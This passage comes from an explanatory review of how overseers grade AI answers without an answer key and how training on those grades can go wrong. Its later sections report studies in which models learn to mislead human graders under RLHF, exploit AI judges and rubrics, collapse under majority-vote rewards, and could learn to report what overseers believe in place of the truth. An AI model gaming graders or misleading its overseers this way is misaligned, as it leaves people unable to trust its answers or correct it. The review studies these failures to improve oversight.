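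Having a correct solution probably helps a critic locate an error. When Recchia and colleagues gave o3 both the correct and the flawed solution to each science question, it found the same first error as the solution's author 79% of the time. The best model without the correct solution did so 69% of the time. An overseer without an answer key should therefore expect critics to sometimes point to the wrong place even when they correctly reject the answer.

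The models worked alone in these tests, so the results don't show how often a judge in a debate accepts a false reason. The second column combines cases where the model missed the error with cases where it named the wrong one. Another model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, which may have introduced further mistakes.

### Critics weaker than the system

A critic may be useful even if it can't name the exact flaw. A reader who doesn't understand a proof can still notice that it never considers negative numbers, and the writer may then be able to fix the gap. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, tested this idea by having a strong model answer a question, a weaker model criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it.

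An 8-billion-parameter model solved 43 of 60 competition mathematics problems on its first attempt and 45 after a critique from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which could solve only 24 itself. With a different pair of models, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on science questions and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions.

Some of these gains may have come from the second attempt itself, because Jin and colleagues did not test the strong model revising its answer without a critique. They did test harmful critiques, chosen because they had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, and even these raised accuracy on the instruction test to 68.3%. On the science questions, at least one of the model's 16 attempts was right for 90.4% of questions with ordinary critiques, 83.8% with no critique and 83.3% with harmful critiques.

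Even if a critique leads to a better answer, the overseer still doesn't know how good either version is. The overseer would have to compare the two or assume that revision usually helps. The researchers' method for training on critiques doesn't avoid this problem, because it keeps only critiques that lead to a correct revised answer, which requires an answer key.

### When the helper is wrong

People who receive help from an AI system may trust it too much. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers concentrated on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time. They showed different groups different parts of its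 work.

Without help, people were right about 71% of the sentences that the fact-checker judged correctly and 62% of those it got wrong. People who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right about 86% of the first group, but were significantly less accurate than unaided raters on the second. The two effects roughly cancelled out. This happened even though the researchers had warned people that the information could be misleading.

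Showing people only the fact-checker's search results and quotations worked better. Accuracy rose to 79% when the fact-checker's verdict was right and stayed about the same, at 64%, when it was wrong. People could use the evidence without being influenced by the verdict.

Jain and colleagues also tried a simple debate, showing raters one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. The debate didn't help raters when the fact-checker was right or hurt them when it was wrong, perhaps because they ignored both arguments. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped significantly. Showing them the full output, including the verdict and the fact-checker's confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help.

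Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar imbalance when they showed people a model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On questions where the model was unsure, this raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model's own answer was right. When the model's answer was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

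Xu and colleagues noticed that suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by offering a nearly correct answer that people could fix. This is encouraging for partly correct answers, but it came from reading individual responses, not from a separate experiment. The participants were also members of the public, and specialists might rely on the model less.

Even a debate that produces the right verdict may influence the judge in other ways. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe but chooses evidence that hints at poor maintenance, which is not the question under debate. They prove that, in a mathematical model of debate, a debater can reveal information about such a side question with little effect on its chance of winning, and that small hints can add up over many rounds. The proof covers how much information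 reaches the judge, not whether the judge comes to believe something false, but a debater with the same freedom could choose true evidence that misleads the judge. This matters more when the judge awards partial credit, because a judge who correctly decides that an answer is wrong may still misjudge how much of it is right.

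## What happens when a model is trained on the grades

Training a model uses many thousands of grades, so the model can learn which kinds of answers the grader overrates. But it can also learn from fair grades even when every answer is wrong, which is the main reason to want partial credit in training.

### Learning from eight failures

Group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a common way to train reasoning models. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the method compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the formula:

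**Advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward)/the group's standard deviation**

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard question and all eight are wrong. If the grader marks answers only right or wrong, every answer gets 0. The mean is also 0, so no answer has an advantage and the model learns nothing. This happens often on hard questions. A model that succeeds 1% of the time fails all eight attempts 92% of the time.

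Now suppose the grader gives partial credit, and the same eight answers get 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.15. The best answer has an advantage of 2.33 and the two worst have −1, so training moves the model towards the best answer, even though it is not fully correct.

Because the formula subtracts the mean, a grader who adds the same amount to every mark does no harm. Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier, because the advantages would be exactly the same if the differences between the eight marks were ten times smaller. If eight answers are equally bad and their marks differ only because the grader is inconsistent, they therefore change the model as much as eight answers that really differ in quality. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division for this or other reasons.

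### When the cautious answer pays better

Partial credit can also discourage a model from attempting a complete answer. Suppose one approach to a problem gives a fully correct answer 30% of the time and otherwise scores 0, while a cautious approach is never fully correct but always scores 0.4. The first approach averages 0.3, so training favours the cautious one. Once all eight answers in a group are cautious, they all score 0.4 and none has an advantage over the others, so nothing pushes the model back towards attempting complete answers.

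Such a reward encourages answers like Proof A, which handles only the easier three quarters of the numbers in the Erdős–Straus conjecture. A model could learn to write up only the easy cases of every problem.

This is not a mistake if answers are judged by their expected closeness to the truth, because the cautious answers are closer on average. The bold approach is better for someone who can recognise a complete answer, because three independent attempts have a 66% chance of producing at least one. An overseer who can't recognise one wouldn't know which of the three to use.

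The incentive also depends on how the failed bold attempts score. If they average 0.2 instead of 0, the bold approach averages 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 and scores higher than the alternative. Another remedy is to square the marks, which reduces 0.4 to 0.16 and leaves a complete answer at 1. Squaring keeps the eight failures in the same order, so the model can still learn from them, but the average reward no longer measures average closeness.

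### Random and systematic errors

Whether grading errors ruin training depends more on their pattern than on their size. In a simple case, an overseer asks for 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest grade.

Let the average answer have a closeness of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that closeness and grading errors both follow normal distributions. The closest of 16 answers is then 1.77 above average, so a perfect grader would gain 1.77 by choosing. An imperfect grader's mark is the closeness plus an error. If the error has a standard deviation of s and a correlation of r with closeness, then:

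**Expected closeness of the chosen answer = 1.77 × (1 + r × s)/√(1 + s² + 2 × r × s)**

The top of the fraction is how much the grade rises, on average, when closeness rises by 1. The bottom is the standard deviation of the grades.

If the error is independent of closeness and varies just as much, r is 0 and s is 1. The fraction is then 1/√2, and the chosen answer is still 1.25 above average. Half of the variation in the grades is noise, but the noise is as likely to raise the grade of a good answer as a bad one.

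If the error is twice as large and has a correlation of −0.6 with closeness, the grader tends to overrate bad answers and underrate good ones. When closeness rises by 1, the error falls by 1.2 on average, so the grade falls by 0.2. The standard deviation of the grades is √(1 + 4 − 2.4), or 1.61. The average closeness of the chosen answer is therefore 1.77 × (−0.2/1.61) = −0.22, which is worse than that of an answer picked at random.

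| Grading error | Best of 16 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 3.24 |
| As large as the spread in closeness, independent | 1.25 | 2.29 |
| Twice as large, independent | 0.79 | 1.45 |
| Twice as large, correlation of −0.6 | −0.22 | −0.40 |

The third row shows that doubling the error isn't enough to make selection harmful. Selection becomes harmful only if r × s is below −1, which means that better answers get lower grades on average. In the last column, choosing from more answers helps when the errors are random and makes things worse when they are systematic enough. Many real graders overrate bad answers without giving better answers lower grades on average. For instance, when OpenAI's o3 graded proofs without help, it roughly halved the gap between good and bad proofs but did not reverse it.

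*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found a similar effect in training when it replaced some correct rewards with wrong ones. If each right-or-wrong reward has a 30% chance of being flipped, a correct answer earns 0.7 on average and a wrong answer 0.3. Correct answers still earn more, but the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.4, so the average update points in the same direction and is smaller. The direction stays the same for any flip rate below 50%.

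They compared flipping rewards at random with flipping them by a rule that took the reward from the longest correct answers and gave it to the shortest wrong ones. The table shows how closely the direction of the resulting update to a small Qwen model matched that of the update from correct rewards, after a correction for sampling noise. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one.

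| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 come from sampling error. With the same number of wrong rewards, random flips left the direction intact, while errors that followed a rule eventually reversed it. Each update combines the rewards from many questions, so errors specific to one question push the model in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, while errors that follow a rule add up.

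The experiment used only right-or-wrong rewards, but the averaging argument does not depend on that. An overseer who gives partial credit erratically may need more data, but more data won't fix a consistent preference for, say, long answers.

### Rewarding the majority answer

An overseer without an answer key can reward a model for answering consistently. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answer each problem 32 times and gave a reward of 1 to every answer that matched the most common one.

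On two of three sets of training problems, a model trained this way reached about the same best accuracy on new problems as one trained with an answer key. On the third, harder set, accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while a model trained with the key kept improving. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earned the maximum reward because all 32 answers matched. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training before the collapse. An overseer can decide when to stop by testing the model on a few problems with known answers.

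*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example in which the model still did the work correctly. Asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a problem about a spinning wheel. Both answers earned full reward. A grader who read the reasoning would have given partial credit for it, but the vote counted only the final answers.

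*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, maximising the majority reward makes the model always give the answer that was initially most likely, whether or not it is right. So it may seem odd that accuracy sometimes improves.

Wilson and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on one question changing the model's answers to others. In the batches they studied, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The rest came from other questions, and the model's majority answer was right on most of those. In a test on 66 hard problems that the majority vote had got wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps of training on other problems, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

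In five models, updates from majority rewards pointed in the same direction as updates from an answer key, within the margin of error. Even so, on a set of 500 problems, the accuracy of a 64-answer majority vote rose from 74.7% to 84.5% after training with the key, but only to 77.2% after training on majority rewards. Wilson and colleagues expect majority rewards to fail where many questions trigger the same misconception, or where training repeats the same questions. Their training runs were also far shorter than the ones that collapsed.

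### Wrong answers that look right

Language models can learn to exploit the weaknesses of human graders without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to approve. They then asked people to judge answers from before and after training, with three minutes to check an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to check a program.

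| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | General preferences between chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. On the reading task, they became better at inventing or selecting evidence for wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

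Two incorrect programs show what this can do to partial credit. The one the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and the one it wrote after training passed only 26.8%. Yet the second passed every test that its human evaluator wrote, while programs like the first often failed the evaluator's first test. Judged by the share of tests passed, the second program was further from correct but looked closer to the evaluator. This is a single example from models that are now old, and the study scored people's verdicts only as right or wrong. Wen and colleagues leave open whether more detailed feedback would be harder to exploit.

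AI graders have the same weakness. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without an answer key. Zhou then trained the model to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The required answer format suppressed the model's reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a comparison run that rewarded correct answers, the judge's acceptance rate rose no faster than accuracy.

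Judges that weren't used in the training also accepted wrong answers more often. The acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. Zhou then tried rewarding only answers that judges from three model families all accepted. The share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. Adding judges didn't help because the judges found the same wrong answers plausible.

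The effect depends on how often the model is wrong. If 20% of answers are correct and a judge accepts all of them, its acceptance rate exceeds the accuracy by 80 points, the largest gap possible at that accuracy. When Zhou let the model reason normally, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap after training was only 9 points. The danger is therefore greatest on questions the model usually gets wrong, which are also the ones where partial credit matters most. Even on such questions, only three of five runs with a Gemma model showed the effect.

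Selection alone can produce a similar gap. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each problem and choose the one it rated best. Compared with taking a single program, this widened the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true success rate from 20 to 59 points. The share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%, so the grades held almost no information about which programs worked.

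Zhou found a remedy for some cases. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told only to check by recalculating. In a related version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer, then accepted that answer only if it matched its own. When this version was used as the reward in training, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

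The remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem, as this one could 93% of the time. On the programming task, the remedy helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse. It also removes partial credit. Every answer that doesn't match the judge's scores 0, so the model again learns nothing from eight different failures. Giving credit for closeness to the judge's answer would bring back the usual problem with imperfect references, where better answers lose marks.

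### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric can give partial credit automatically. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the usual reward, in which an AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion:

**Reward = total weight of the criteria met/total weight of all the criteria**

Models learn to meet more of the rubric's criteria, but their answers can get worse in ways the rubric does not cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trained model that beat the original when strong judges used the rubric but lost to it when similar judges compared the answers without one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The judge using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Ratings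 rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

The survey traces this to the rubric's criteria. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should include, so adding claims could earn points and seldom lost any. If errors carry no penalty, a one-point claim with a 30% chance of being right adds 0.3 points on average. If each error loses a point, the average is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the model does better to leave the claim out. With a penalty of w points, a one-point claim is worth including only if its chance of being right is above w/(1 + w), which is 50% for a penalty of one point.

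A penalty for false claims would discourage guessing, but only if the grader can spot false claims that the rubric doesn't mention. Without an answer key, spotting these is much harder than checking whether an expected claim is present.

A stronger judge reduces the problem because it is less likely to credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, but it can't correct for what the rubric leaves out. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* instead leaves out a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies during training.

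*Rubric Dropout* checks for exploitation by having a stronger judge from a different model family regrade the answers every 20 steps. If the training judge's scores rise above the stronger judge's, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. But the stronger judge has no answer key either, and in Zhou's experiments, answers that fooled the training judges also fooled a larger one.

### Rewarding what the overseer believes

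An overseer might avoid these problems by training the model only on questions they can grade correctly, then asking it harder ones. But the model may have learned to give the answers the overseer would believe. Paul Christiano and colleagues raised this in 2021 as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report its knowledge of things its overseers can't observe.

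Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make the problem precise with two definitions:

- An answer is **truthful** if it gives the actual value of whatever the question asks about.
- An answer is **honest** if it gives the value that the model itself considers most probable.

An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee makes a wrong call because they trusted a linesman's mistaken report. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers and true answers are the same for a sufficiently capable model with enough information to identify the truth. Rewarding such a model for true answers would therefore also reward honesty.

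But an overseer who can't observe the truth can only reward answers that match their own best guess. A model could earn that reward by predicting what the overseer will believe and giving that as its answer. Friedl and colleagues call such a model an evaluation simulator and prove two results about it.

If the overseer makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, then every model that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. Suppose a model is 95% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. If the overseer gets a random 10% of questions wrong, "yes" will match the overseer's belief with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, so the honest answer still has the higher expected reward. If the errors are systematic, so that the overseer always wrongly believes "no" on questions of this type, and the model has noticed, only "no" earns the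 reward.

The second result covers an overseer who makes no mistakes in training but would make some on other questions. During training, "say what is true" and "say what the overseer believes" lead to the same answers, so the rewards can't show which the model has learned. If nothing else in the training method favors one capable model over another, it may produce the evaluation simulator. The two kinds of model would differ only on questions where the overseer is wrong, and there the overseer would approve of the false answer.

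The proofs make several assumptions:

- The model and the overseer describe the world with the same set of variables.
- The model is not mistaken about what it observes directly.
- Each question asks for the value of one variable, and the model answers with a single value.
- The overseer's best guess is the right one to make from what they can observe.

The first result also requires that the model's answer affects only its reward, and that the best way to answer depends on what the world is like. It holds for almost all such situations.

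The second result shows that correct grades cannot guarantee an honest model, but not that a dishonest one is likely, so "impossibility" is a strong word for it. Training might still favour honesty, for instance because reporting the truth is simpler than modelling the overseer. Only experiments can show how often that happens. The programs that passed evaluators' own tests in Wen and colleagues' study are a warning, because the model had never seen those tests in training.

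The theorems do not cover partial credit, but the same reasoning applies. An overseer who has misread the forecast and thinks rain unlikely will reward "cold, dry and windy" more than "cold, rainy and windy", even if the model has correct information that it is raining. When the overseer marks each item separately, the highest-scoring answer repeats the overseer's best guess on every item. Laudan's objection to estimates of closeness would lead us to expect this.

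If the overseer is wrong about one item in ten, an honest answer scores 0.9 under partial credit and 0 under all-or-nothing marking, while an answer that repeats the overseer's mistake scores 1 under both. When a GRPO group contains only these two kinds of answer, partial credit does not soften the penalty for honesty, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which makes a gap of 0.1 count as much as a gap of 1. Without that division, partial credit would weaken the push towards the overseer's mistake but not remove it.

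The second result applies to training methods that depend only on a model's behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that look inside the model. Wen and colleagues tried one that searches a model's internal activity for signs that an answer is wrong. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty programs, but it did little better than chance on the models that had learned through ordinary training to mislead people.
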